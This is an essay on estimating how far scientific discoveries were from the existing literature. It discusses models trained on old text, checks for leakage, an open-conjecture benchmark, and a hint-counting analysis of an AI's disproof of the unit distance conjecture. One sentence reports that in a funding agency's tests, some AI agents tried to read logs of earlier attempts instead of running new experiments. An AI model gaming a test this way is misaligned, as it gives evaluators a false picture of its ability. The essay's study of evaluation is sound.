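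Palessandro also constructs an infinite system in which every variable that could ever matter is on a known list, yet no algorithm can determine, for every variable, whether it will ever matter. This is equivalent to the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will ever stop, which Turing proved no algorithm can solve for all programs. So even with a complete list of possibilities, we may be unable to tell which of them will become important.

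In mathematics, a computer can list every proof in a formal system by generating all strings of symbols in order of length and checking each one. If a conjecture has a proof, this search will eventually find it, but there is no general way to know how long that will take. Kauffman's claim is therefore less of a problem for a precisely stated conjecture than for biology, or for deciding which questions to ask.

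Some probabilities can be estimated without listing the possible outcomes. The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance of finding a new species, but it cannot give the chance of finding a particular one. A language model can assign a probability to any sentence, including a new one. A model trained only on text from before a discovery can therefore assign a probability to a sentence describing it, although whoever chooses that sentence already knows what was discovered.

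## Rerunning a discovery with models that have not read it

Researchers can give a problem to a model trained only on text from before the solution was discovered, let it try many times and count how often it succeeds. If it succeeds in *k* of *n* attempts, the surprisal of the solution is about −log₂(*k*/*n*) bits. This method doesn't require a list of candidate solutions, so it could cover new theories and proofs as well as new uses for drugs. But models trained only on old text are still weak, and the most informative results so far come from modern models working on problems that were still unsolved.

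### The 1911 test

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis suggested testing for artificial general intelligence by training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could produce general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915 (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*). In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose testing AI systems more generally on known scientific breakthroughs.

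Because Einstein succeeded, Hassabis assumes that the knowledge available in 1911 was enough, and he uses the test to measure the model's ability. To use it to measure how close the literature was to the discovery, we would already have to know that the model was good enough.

The choice of cutoff year also matters. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit does not quite fit Newton's theory. In 1900, Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita published the mathematics Einstein would need. Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the Sun bends starlight. A model with a cutoff at the end of 1911 would start with all of this, but one with a cutoff of 1906 would have to find the link between gravity and acceleration for itself.

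Some researchers doubt that current systems could rediscover general relativity. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that there were too few observations for anyone to infer the theory from data, so the hard part was forming the axioms. He thinks a language model could plausibly deduce the theory's consequences from Einstein's axioms, but could not come up with them. A rerun could test this by giving the axioms to some copies of a model and withholding them from others. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) places general relativity among discoveries that need a new mathematical framework and lists no discovery of this kind by an AI system, although the framework for general relativity was new mainly to physicists.

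### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried a version of the test with an earlier cutoff. He trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, hoping it would produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. The model mostly failed, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper report by 张 (2026) on a feature in *Nature*. It could write plausible sentences about physics, but usually imitated the style of old texts.

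Hla described experiments to the model, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a closed lift, who cannot tell whether gravity or acceleration is pressing them to the floor. The thought experiment gave the model one of the main ideas of general relativity, so even a success would not have shown that the literature of 1900 was enough by itself.

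The model's best answer was that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses. This resembles Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in separate packets of energy. But in the 1890s George Stokes had suggested that X-rays were a succession of independent pulses in the ether, and the model may simply have applied his phrase to light. A promising answer from a historical model needs to be checked against its training text, just as an AI system's proof needs to be checked against the existing literature.

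### Building a model of 1913

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) explains in detail how to build such a model. The paper's model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It was trained on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from scanned books in Harvard's library.

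Old books contain modern additions such as library stamps, catalogue numbers, donors' notes and web addresses, so the team wrote rules to remove them. An earlier model trained on texts from nineteenth-century London outputs "Digitized by Google". The team also built TypewriterLM's token vocabulary from the old text, because a standard vocabulary includes pieces of modern words.

The model then had to learn to answer questions. Developers usually teach this with answers written by people or by other AI models, which would bring in modern knowledge. Luo and colleagues instead required every word of an answer, apart from small words such as "the", to come from a passage in the old text. They made 1,000 examples this way. Claude Opus, a modern model, wrote a question to fit each answer, and people checked the questions for later knowledge. The team then trained TypewriterLM to write such questions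 itself, which gave another 287,860 examples. A modern model helped choose which examples to keep, so some modern judgement may remain.

To check for leakage, the team collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. They gave the model a description of each event and its year, and measured

surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) / length of the text in bytes.

This measure divides surprisal by the length of the text, so that long and short descriptions are comparable. In models with historical cutoffs, it was higher for events after the cutoff, while in Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, it stayed fairly flat. In a second test, the team asked the models questions on 1,744 of the events, including when they happened. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests that later text leaked into the training data.

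These checks can find widespread leakage, but they cannot rule out leakage about one particular discovery. If one token in 10,000 came from a book with the wrong date, that would be 5.4 million tokens, or about 45 books. A single relativity textbook among them could spoil the 1911 test while hardly changing the average surprise.

Other historical models do leak later knowledge. Talkie-1930, a larger model by Nick Levine and colleagues with a 1930 cutoff, can name the US president of 1936. 张 reports that it also sometimes answers questions about the 1950s correctly, which makes a lucky guess less likely. Hla's page for one of his models, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, notes that his standard version "includes some post-1900 data", which is why he trained a cleaner one. The cleaner model's later training includes reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others. These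 rewards can also leak modern knowledge, because anyone who knows modern physics may reward answers that sound like it.

Inventing the thing to be discovered avoids the problem of misdated books, but models can still cheat in other ways. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, tested AI agents in simulated worlds with hidden rules. In early runs, some agents tried to read logs of previous attempts instead of working out the rules from new experiments.

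### What a failure shows

Models trained on old text do poorly even on school science. Luo and colleagues tested several of them on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which guessing would get about 25 per cent right.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (Hla) | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
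| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

The comparison puts the old models at a slight disadvantage, since the questions use modern English and some modern ideas. Even so, a model that does no better than guessing on the harder questions was unlikely to discover quantum mechanics, so we can learn almost nothing from its failure about the physics literature of 1900.

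A weak model's failure to make a discovery is little evidence that the texts it was given were insufficient. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that some old texts contain enough for a capable reader to make the discovery. If they do, a strong model would succeed 80 per cent of the time and a weak one 2 per cent. If they don't, neither would succeed. A failure by the strong model would then lower the chance that the texts were sufficient from 50 to 17 per cent, while a failure by the weak one would lower it only to 49.5 per cent.

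It would help to test historical models on easier discoveries first, such as results that scientists reached soon after the cutoff without much trouble. If a model misses most of those, there is no point in testing whether it can derive general relativity.

Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues tested whether a model could find the law of gravity from data they knew was sufficient. They gave it orbital motion data from simulated planetary systems that all followed Newton's laws. According to 张, the model produced a different law for each system, all of them wrong. Since the data was sufficient, the failure must have come from the model or the way the team trained it.

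Old text is also scarce and uneven. TypewriterLM's training text has a cutoff of 1913 but includes only a small part of the literature before then. Scientific papers from the Royal Society make up only 0.13 per cent of it, and all of it is in English. Einstein and Max Planck published mostly in German, so it includes few of the papers that mattered most for relativity and quantum theory.

Comparing models with different cutoffs could help, because weaknesses they share would matter less. Hla has also made *GPT-1905*, which is the same size as GPT-1900 and was trained on about 40 billion tokens of English books and newspapers. According to its page, its training covers Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not special relativity. If GPT-1905 solved a problem that GPT-1900 could not, the texts from those five years would be a likely reason, provided the two models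 were otherwise trained similarly.

### Discovering zero

A small experiment on arithmetic avoids many of these problems because the researchers controlled all the training data about numbers. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested whether a language model could discover zero. They trained models on 10,000 sums, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13, that never used zero as a number. The digit 0 appeared only as a placeholder in answers such as 10. Babylonian scribes likewise used a placeholder long before anyone treated zero as a number. The models then had to solve problems such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

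Some of the models had first learned English from web pages. To keep arithmetic out, Zeng and colleagues turned most numerals into words and dropped any page that still contained mathematical symbols, which left 45 per cent of the pages. The word "zero" presumably remained in the text, but the models could not have learned from these pages to connect it with the symbol.

None of the models could handle zero at first, whether or not they had learned English, though they could handle another digit that the researchers held back in the same way. They improved substantially after training on tens or hundreds of examples with zero, and those that had learned English needed about half as many examples as those that had not.

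The training sums arguably contained enough to work out zero. A sum such as 5 + 3 − 3 = 5 shows that adding a number and then taking it away changes nothing. A person could probably have inferred from this that 3 − 3 = 0, so the failure seems to lie with the models, which were tiny by modern standards. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that no learner can form a hypothesis that needs more powerful concepts than it already has. The experiment does not settle whether he was right, because small models might fail for more ordinary reasons.

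The number of extra examples a model needs is a rough measure of how far away the solution was. This is useful when the model fails outright, because its success rate then shows only that the solution was far away. In this experiment, the distance also depended on what else the model had read, even though the web pages contained no sums.

### Hiding the names

Modern models are much stronger than historical ones, but they have read about the famous discoveries. One way to use them anyway is to describe a discovery without the words that identify it. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, turns landmark discoveries into puzzles without their technical terms.

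*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small experiment that measures how much the names matter. A model with 20 billion parameters read about five scientific disputes, three historical and two invented. Each had two rival explanations, and the model had to identify the one that reinterpreted the existing theory. It tried three versions of each dispute, 12 times each. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

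| Dispute | Names shown | Names hidden | Names and statistics hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented disputes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The researchers conclude that on these five disputes the model behaved as though it were recalling the answer. That is a natural reading of the overall figures, but it does not fit the invented disputes, which had no history for the model to remember. Hiding the names in those disputes lowered the model's score from 83 to 25 per cent, a larger drop than for the three historical disputes together (from 89 to 64 per cent). The names may have contained hints, or the disguised versions may have been harder to follow. The researchers note that renaming things makes models worse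 even at school arithmetic.

With relativity, by contrast, the model was right every time even with the names hidden, because it could recognise the theory from the expression (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2), whatever the letters stood for. Disguises are therefore least reliable in mathematics and theoretical physics, where a formula alone can identify the result.

Choosing between two explanations is also much easier than thinking of one, because the choice requires only one bit of information and the researchers have already supplied the rest of the discovery.

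### Open problems

Researchers can test the strongest available model on an open problem without having to hide anything from it, because nobody has found a solution. The First Proof questions were different because they had answers that were unpublished. Testing a model on an open problem measures how close today's literature is to a solution.

FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 conjectures that Adamczewski and Bloom released in 2026, is the most systematic test of this kind. Bloom selected them from 652 open problems as the most difficult and interesting, and required that a human's solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, working alone and without internet access, within a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had an offline library of 476,000 papers and software for calculations.

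A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) resolved none. All five worked on the same conjectures with the same library, so the differences in results reflect the models and their training. If the study had used only the other four models, all 68 conjectures would have looked equally far from a solution.

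If a model succeeds, the existing text was sufficient for that system with its prompt, tools and budget, but it may still have been far from sufficient for a person. In 1934 Erdős and Paul Turán proved that the number of different primes that divide the sums of pairs from a set of *n* whole numbers grows at least as fast as log *n*. Erdős later asked several times for a better bound (problem 126), and GPT-6 Astra proved a bound of √*n* by a fairly short and elementary argument. The content gap now looks small, but mathematicians had failed to close it for decades.

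A failure is hard to interpret even with a strong model. The model may find a correct argument but be unable to write it in Lean, perhaps because Lean's library lacks a standard theorem that the argument needs. The run may also reach its spending limit. GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 1, about sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums, for $405 in the same run. It went over the limit because the software undercharged for its work, so Adamczewski and Bloom did not count this result, though it would have counted with a limit of $500.

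### What a repeat rate shows

Adamczewski and Bloom also let GPT-6 Astra try the conjectures again, often with larger budgets. Over all its attempts it resolved five:

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Colouring graphs | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Primes dividing sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Sets with different subset sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
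| 548 | Trees inside graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Graphs that avoid a pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The repeat rate distinguishes a solution that a model reaches reliably from one that it reached by luck. Six successes in six attempts suggest, with 95 per cent confidence, a true success rate of at least 54 per cent, so the solution to problem 74 was less than one bit away for this model. One success in three attempts is compatible with any rate from 1 to 91 per cent, or a distance of about 0.1 to 7 bits.

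One in three is probably too high an estimate of the success rate for problems 548 and 571, because we single them out only because they were solved. GPT-6 Astra resolved none of another 56 conjectures, which had between two and five completed attempts each, 172 in all. Including problems 548 and 571, which it solved once each, it succeeded in 2 of 178 attempts, or 1.1 per cent. If every attempt on all 58 conjectures had that same chance of success, we would still expect about two to be solved by luck. The results for problems 74 and 126 are far too consistent to be explained this way.

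Three failed attempts are weak evidence about any one conjecture, because even with a 30 per cent success rate, all three would fail about a third of the time. But the 172 failures together suggest that the average success rate on the 56 conjectures is below 2 per cent.

These estimates treat the attempts as independent trials under the same conditions, but the budgets and the setup varied. The successes also come from a single model, so, as with the two encryption proofs, they are much weaker evidence about whether a different model or a mathematician would find the solution.

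Several different solutions to the same problem suggest that a solver did not need one particular idea, which makes it more plausible that someone else would have found a solution too. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three different arguments, as do the four proofs of problem 126. The two disproofs of problem 1 are essentially the same.

Cost is another way to express the distance. GPT-6 Astra solved problem 74 in every attempt, at an average of about $160 per attempt. The run on all 68 conjectures cost roughly $20,000 for two solutions, or $10,000 each. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 for five solutions, or over $44,000 each, because most of the money went on conjectures that the model never solved. Prices change quickly, so such figures should include the date and the model's name.

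### Whether the library helped

Researchers tested whether the offline library helped models on OEIS Open, a related benchmark of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. Access to the library made no difference to how many conjectures the models solved. A higher success rate would have been direct evidence that the papers in the library contained useful parts of the solutions.

The literature may still have been important. The models had probably read many of the same papers in training, so they kept that knowledge when the library was removed. They may also have been poor at searching the library, or the conjectures may have needed little beyond standard techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom kept the library in their own test because later models might make better use of it.

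For the same reason, the effective cutoff date for FrontierMath Erdős is the end of each model's training, not the library's end date of 2022. The models had also learned from later text. Testing whether a particular paper was needed would require training a model without it and running the problem again. That is feasible for models as small as those in the zero experiment, but would be extremely expensive for one as large as GPT-6 Astra.

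## How many hints an expert would have needed

Success rates and running costs show how far a solution was from a particular AI model. To measure how far it was from human experts, one can ask how much they would have needed to be told to finish the proof themselves. The mathematician Tim Gowers has sketched a way to score this, based on discussions in his Cambridge research group on automatic theorem proving. He tried it on OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, in the remarks that Alon and colleagues published on the proof.

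### Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million digits that repeat 01 have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, but a million random digits have high complexity because the program has to contain more or less all of them.

Gowers calls his measure "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". It uses a series of hints given to an expert in place of a program run on a computer. The measure is the fewest bits of hint from which the expert could reconstruct the proof.

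The number of bits cannot be the whole score. There are only 2ᵏ possible hints of *k* bits, so an expert with unlimited time could do without the right one by trying them all. Gowers therefore suggests a score of roughly

2ᵏ + *t*

where *k* is the length of the hints in bits and *t* is the time the expert needs to reconstruct the proof once she has them. The first term is the cost of finding the hints by brute force, and it doubles with every extra bit.

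As an example, we use two invented proofs. We assume that trying out a possible hint takes an hour, so both terms are in hours, and we choose the hint length that gives the lowest score.

| Length of hint | Hours to finish proof A | Score for A | Hours to finish proof B | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,001 | 100,000 | 100,001 |
| 3 bits | 40 | 48 | 50,000 | 50,008 |
| 12 bits | 2 | 4,098 | 10 | 4,106 |

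Proof A scores 48 and proof B scores 4,106. Proof B is much harder to find because no hint shorter than 12 bits helps very much. Someone who had read both might still think them about equally easy, since an expert with a 12-bit hint can finish either one within about a working day.

Gowers acknowledges that the formula is rough. It leaves out the time an expert would spend on wrong hints before giving up on them. If each wrong hint took as long as the right one, the total time would be 2ᵏ × *t*, or 320 hours for proof A and 40,960 for proof B.

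### Surprising hints cost more

Counting the bits in a hint requires a code. Gowers imagines a "hint book" of general advice, in which the most frequently useful hints have the shortest codes. "Look for a proof" and "look for a counterexample" might have the codes 0 and 1, so each would take one bit.

A one-bit hint can save far more than half the work if the expert was nearly sure of the opposite. Gowers had thought a little about the unit distance problem, but it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. He was too convinced it was true, because mathematicians had already proved a related conjecture that would follow from it. So he thinks the hint to look for a counterexample should count as more than one bit.

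Surprisal is a natural measure of a hint's size. If experts gave the conjecture a 5 per cent chance of being false, then telling them it was false would give them −log₂ 0.05, or 4.3 bits. A mathematician who divided her time according to those odds would spend one hour in 20 looking for a counterexample, so a search that needed 40 hours would take her 800 hours of work. If she had thought both answers equally likely, it would have taken 80.

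### Erdős's grid

The unit distance problem is to find the most pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart when you place *n* points on a plane. In the example from Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, nine points in a row can give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12.

In 1946 Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. If neighbouring grid points are 1/5 apart, two points are one unit apart when the straight-line distance between them is five grid steps. Away from the edges, every point has 12 others at that distance, because 0² + 5² and 3² + 4² both equal 25. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* works through this example and a finer grid with a spacing of 1/√65, where each point has 16 others at distance one because 1² + 8² and 4² + 7² both equal 65.

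A finer grid does not always give more pairs of points at distance one, because points near the edge have fewer neighbours at that distance. A 16-by-16 grid has 480 such pairs with spacing 1, 976 with spacing 1/5, and 912 with spacing 1/√65.

For large grids, a good choice of spacing comes from multiplying different primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4:

| Squared distance, in grid steps | Neighbours at distance one | Distance, in grid steps |
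|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 2.2 |
| 5 × 13 = 65 | 16 | 8.1 |
| 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 | 32 | 33.2 |
| 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 = 32,045 | 64 | 179.0 |

Each new prime doubles the number of neighbours. But the primes keep getting larger, so each doubling requires a larger increase in the size of the grid than the last. As a result, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no other arrangement could do substantially better. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved that the number of pairs cannot grow faster than *n*^(4/3), but this limit is well above the one Erdős conjectured, so he could still have been wrong.

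### Three hints

Gowers suggests that an expert might have needed hints like these:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Generalise the best known construction.
3. Use number fields of higher and higher degree, but only primes of limited size.

He took the third from Will Sawin of Princeton, after asking him what would have helped.

The second hint works because the grid is a simple case of something more general. The point *a* steps across and *b* steps up can be written as the complex number *a* + *b*i, called a Gaussian integer. Among these numbers, 5 is no longer prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i), and 13 equals (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Choosing one factor of each gives

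(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and
(2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i,

which are two of the 16 neighbours when the squared distance is 65. Each prime doubles the number of neighbours because it offers a choice between two factors. An expert who wanted to generalise this would naturally replace the Gaussian integers with the integers of another *number field*, a system made by adding solutions of equations, such as i or √2, to the rational numbers.

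The third hint concerns the field's *degree*, its number of dimensions over the rational numbers. The Gaussian integers belong to a field of degree two. In a field of higher degree, an ordinary prime can split into many pairs of factors, and each pair doubles the number of neighbours. The points form a grid in a space of many dimensions, and the construction projects this grid onto the plane.

Tao compares the constructions with a rough formula in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. If all the primes are of about size *T*, then

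number of pairs at distance one ≈ *n*^(1 + log 2 / log *T*).

Erdős kept the degree fixed and used more and more primes, so *T* grew and the extra term in the exponent shrank towards zero. OpenAI's model kept the extra term from shrinking by fixing the primes and raising the degree instead.

This formula is optimistic, because raising the degree also has drawbacks. The integers of the field become sparser, and they may no longer factorise uniquely. Suppose three primes split completely, so that each extra dimension multiplies the number of neighbours by 2³ = 8, but the drawbacks divide it by 5. The number then grows by a factor of 1.6 per dimension. If the number of points grows by a factor of 1,000 per dimension, each point has about *n*^0.068 neighbours. The conjecture is false as long as that exponent stays above zero, however small it is.

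Gowers thinks the full series of hints is fairly short, but gives no total. For illustration, if the first hint contains 4.3 bits of information, the second 3 and the third 8, the total is 15.3 bits, or about 41,000 possible combinations of hints. If the first hint contained only one bit, there would be about 4,100 combinations, so the experts' confidence in the conjecture would have made the solution ten times harder to find.

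More hints may be necessary. Sawin thought the third hint would help an expert make substantial progress, but would probably not reduce the rest of the proof to an exercise. Gowers says he doesn't know enough algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail.

### What was already in print

Sawin (2026), in *An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem*, explains where the main steps of the proof come from. Three of them have close precedents:

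- **Golod–Shafarevich.** In the 1960s Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to build infinite towers of number fields in which the costs of raising the degree stay under control.
- **Hajir–Maire–Ramakrishna.** The chosen primes must keep splitting completely all the way up the tower. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had published a way to arrange this for a different purpose.
- **Ellenberg–Venkatesh.** The proof sorts products of factors into classes. There are more products than classes, so some class must contain several, and comparing two from the same class produces a number of the required kind. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar argument, but needed only one such number, whereas the unit distance proof needs a great many.

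The new part was connecting these methods to points in the plane. Other mathematicians had counted numbers of absolute value 1 in a single number field, but nobody had published a way to get more unit distances by letting the degree grow. Alon and colleagues call two short lemmas the "key novelty". One gives many suitable numbers in a field, and the other turns them into points in the plane with many pairs at distance 1.

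Gowers says that for ideas already in the literature, an expert would need either no hint or just a general one to "look it up". The number of hints depends on what the expert already knows. A number theorist would know where to look for Golod–Shafarevich towers, but a geometer who had never heard of them would have to find the right paper. Picking one paper out of 476,000, the size of Adamczewski and Bloom's offline library, takes 18.9 bits of information.

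The hints should also lead to the easiest proof, which is not always the first one. The original paper, OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, uses towers based on powers of three and a set of primes that split. Victor Wang suggested using powers of two, and Sawin noticed after reading the proof that a single prime was enough. The version by Alon and colleagues takes only a few pages if the reader has taken a graduate course in algebraic number theory. An estimate based on OpenAI's version would have included avoidable difficulties.

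Computer experiments with small numbers of points would not have given anyone the idea. Understanding AI shows an arrangement of 1,345 points, built similarly to the new construction, with 5,916 pairs at distance one, while a square grid of 1,296 points has 7,632. Sawin proved that the number of such pairs among *n* points can grow at least as fast as *n*^1.014, and Tao's post puts the best exponent as of July 2026 at about 1.036. Even with that exponent, comparing the formulas suggests that the new construction overtakes the grid only when *n* has more than 100 million digits.

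### How the experts explain the 80 years

If so few hints were missing, it is surprising that nobody had supplied them. Noga Alon thinks it is fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. In April 2026 Thomas Bloom put it on a list of his top ten Erdős problems, partly to show that not all Erdős problems were easy. The AI solved it about a month later.

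Bloom's explanation is that a good mathematician would have had to meet four conditions at once:

1. Spend significant time on the problem.
2. Try seriously to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős had often said he believed it.
3. Think it worth a lot of time to extend the grid to other number fields.
4. Know enough class field theory, the part of number theory behind the towers, to see that existing theorems could finish the job.

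Only the last of these is about knowledge, so Bloom's list mainly explains why the wait was long. Suppose 20 mathematicians a year met the first condition, one in ten of them also met the second, one in ten of those the third, and one in ten of those the fourth. If everyone who met all four succeeded, the expected wait would be 50 years. But the last two conditions are correlated, because people who know class field theory are more likely to try number fields. If everyone who met the third condition also met the fourth, the expected wait would be only five years.

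Sawin adds a reason why even a well-informed expert might have stopped early. The obvious way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick another number field and then use more and more primes, as Erdős did. Sawin shows that this gives essentially the same bound for every field. An expert who tried several fields would have seen no sign that the choice mattered, and so would have had no reason to try an infinite sequence of them. The second hint therefore leads first to a dead end, and the third is more valuable than it looks because it gives the expert a reason to continue despite these results.

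Tsimerman's failed attempt is the closest thing to a test of the hints on a human expert. Boris Alexeev had suggested the approach to him, so he already had the first two hints, and he thought of half of the third (raising the degree) himself. He worked on the problem only briefly, but his experience suggests that *t*, the time to finish the proof with the hints, was not small. He points out that a solver still has to choose the size of the primes, the size of the region that contains the points and how much splitting to demand, and that it is hard to keep track of how these choices interact. He warns that it is tempting to look at a finished proof and "declare it obvious after the fact".

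Melanie Matchett Wood is more confident that people could have found the proof. She believes the same experts would have succeeded if they had met a month earlier to look for a counterexample and spent as long on it as they later spent studying the AI's proof. But she adds that without the AI's proof, nobody had any particular reason to bring them together.

However, her imagined team would already have received most of the hints. Asking it to find a counterexample gives it the first hint. Choosing people who know about towers of number fields gives it much of the other two, because without the proof nobody would have known that this was the right expertise. If there were 32 plausible kinds of specialist to invite, choosing the right kind would be worth five bits. Her claim may well be true, but it describes the content gap for a team that had this help.

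Arul Shankar makes the best case that the proof took ingenuity. He divides the new idea into two changes. First, Erdős fixed the field and varied the primes, and the AI did the reverse, which some number theorists do routinely. Second, the AI used a tower of fields whose degree keeps growing, which is much less common. Shankar calls the proof very "human" but extremely ingenious, and thinks it shows that AI models can have original ideas.

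These views are more compatible than they sound. Wood is talking about a team with the right background and instructions, Bloom about the chance that such people would turn up, and Shankar about the quality of the step itself. A step that takes one sentence to state may still be one that very few people would take.

### How the model got there

The model began with a slight advantage over most human experts. According to Scientific American, the OpenAI team asked it whether Erdős was right, which left both answers open. Shankar found that most of the model's reasoning went into trying to build a counterexample, which suggests that it did not share the experts' confidence in the conjecture. The first hint was therefore probably worth much less than 4.3 bits to the model. OpenAI also hadn't picked out this problem as promising. OpenAI (2026) says that it was testing a general-purpose model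 on a collection of Erdős problems.

OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* records many failed ideas. One was to start from a point and take or skip a step of length one in each of *d* directions. This gives 2ᵈ points, each with *d* neighbours at distance one, which is far fewer unit distances than Erdős's grid has for large *n*. The model also tried roots of unity (evenly spaced points on a circle) and arrangements borrowed from finite number systems. It then wrote that a counterexample might need coordinates of enormous degree, and that "Number fields deserve a closer look." By then it had found the first two hints without help and was close to the third.

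This document is an edited summary, so it may make the search look more orderly than it was. Scientific American reported that no outside expert had seen the original output.

OpenAI later ran the model on the problem repeatedly. Understanding AI reports that the model succeeded about half the time with the largest budget, so for this model the solution was about one bit away. Understanding AI also reports that Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, got the publicly available GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture with a small hint. To measure how much that hint helped, we would also need to know how often GPT-5.5 succeeds without it.

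### Giving the same hint for another problem

Soon after the announcement, four mathematicians used one of the same hints on a different problem, which concerns how many different sums and products can be made from pairs of numbers in a set. A number may be paired with itself. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} has 7 different sums and 9 products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} has 10 sums and 7 products. Erdős conjectured that for large sets, at least one of the two counts must be nearly the square of the set's size.

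Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The Sum-Product Conjecture Is False for Real Numbers*, built sets of real numbers for which both counts are substantially smaller. They say that the unit distance result inspired them to look again at number fields of large degree. They took a known example by Antal Balog and Trevor Wooley, which mixes the two kinds of set above but falls well short of a counterexample, and made a version of it in many dimensions. The final proof needed much less number theory than the unit distance proof. GPT-5.5 Pro suggested one short lemma, but the main ideas came from the four mathematicians.

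Bloom had already thought about this problem quite a bit. In an interview quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, he said that once you know something might be possible, "you're willing to try a bit harder". The hint he describes is mostly encouragement. It made him more willing to spend time on an approach that had looked unpromising, but it gave him no new theorem.

This is good evidence that one hint can be enough, though it was not a controlled experiment. Two of the four, Bloom and Sawin, had just studied the unit distance proof in detail, so they knew both that the method worked and how. They may also have chosen this problem because it suited the method, and counting only successes would leave out any problems where the same hint failed.

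The hint has also become shorter. Tao notes in his post that a paper by Cosmin Pohoata names the technique "vertical amplification". In a hint book written in 2025, the advice to let the degree grow would have needed a long entry, if it appeared at all. A new edition could give it a short code. The length of a series of hints therefore depends on the book's cutoff date, even for the same proof.

Tao can also imagine a history in which someone first found a weaker improvement on Erdős's grid, like the one Claude Mythos later produced, and then strengthened it with Golod–Shafarevich towers. Each step would have needed fewer hints than going straight to OpenAI's result.

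### Proofs that would need more hints

Gowers at first mistakenly thought that the AI had proved the conjecture, and he spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be obsolete. He was relieved the next morning to learn that it had found a counterexample. He had expected a proof to need a major new idea, but could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

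Gowers chose a proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz as an example of one that needs more hints. It concerns a related problem, which asks for the smallest number of different distances that *n* points can determine. Erdős's grid has about *n*/√(log *n*) different distances, and Guth and Katz proved that there must always be at least about *n*/log *n*, which is nearly as many. Gowers suspects that an expert would have needed quite a bit more guidance to find their proof, because several of its ideas had no obvious connection to the problem. He says he is "speculating wildly", and nobody has written out the two sets of hints to compare them.

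If he is right, visible progress on a problem is a poor guide to how close it is to a solution. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) points out that the distinct distances problem had seen extensive progress, while many papers on the unit distance problem had brought little improvement. Yet the unit distance problem may have needed fewer hints.

Gowers (2026) returned to the subject in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, a few days after OpenAI announced that a model had solved ten major open problems. He says that experts often react to such results with amazement, then realise that a suitable person could have found the solution quite easily with "the right small hint". He notes that the most famous results by language models up to then were nearly all examples or counterexamples. He suspects that some of these suit a solver who knows a great deal of mathematics and can try many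 unlikely ideas, but he does not think models have a special gift for them.

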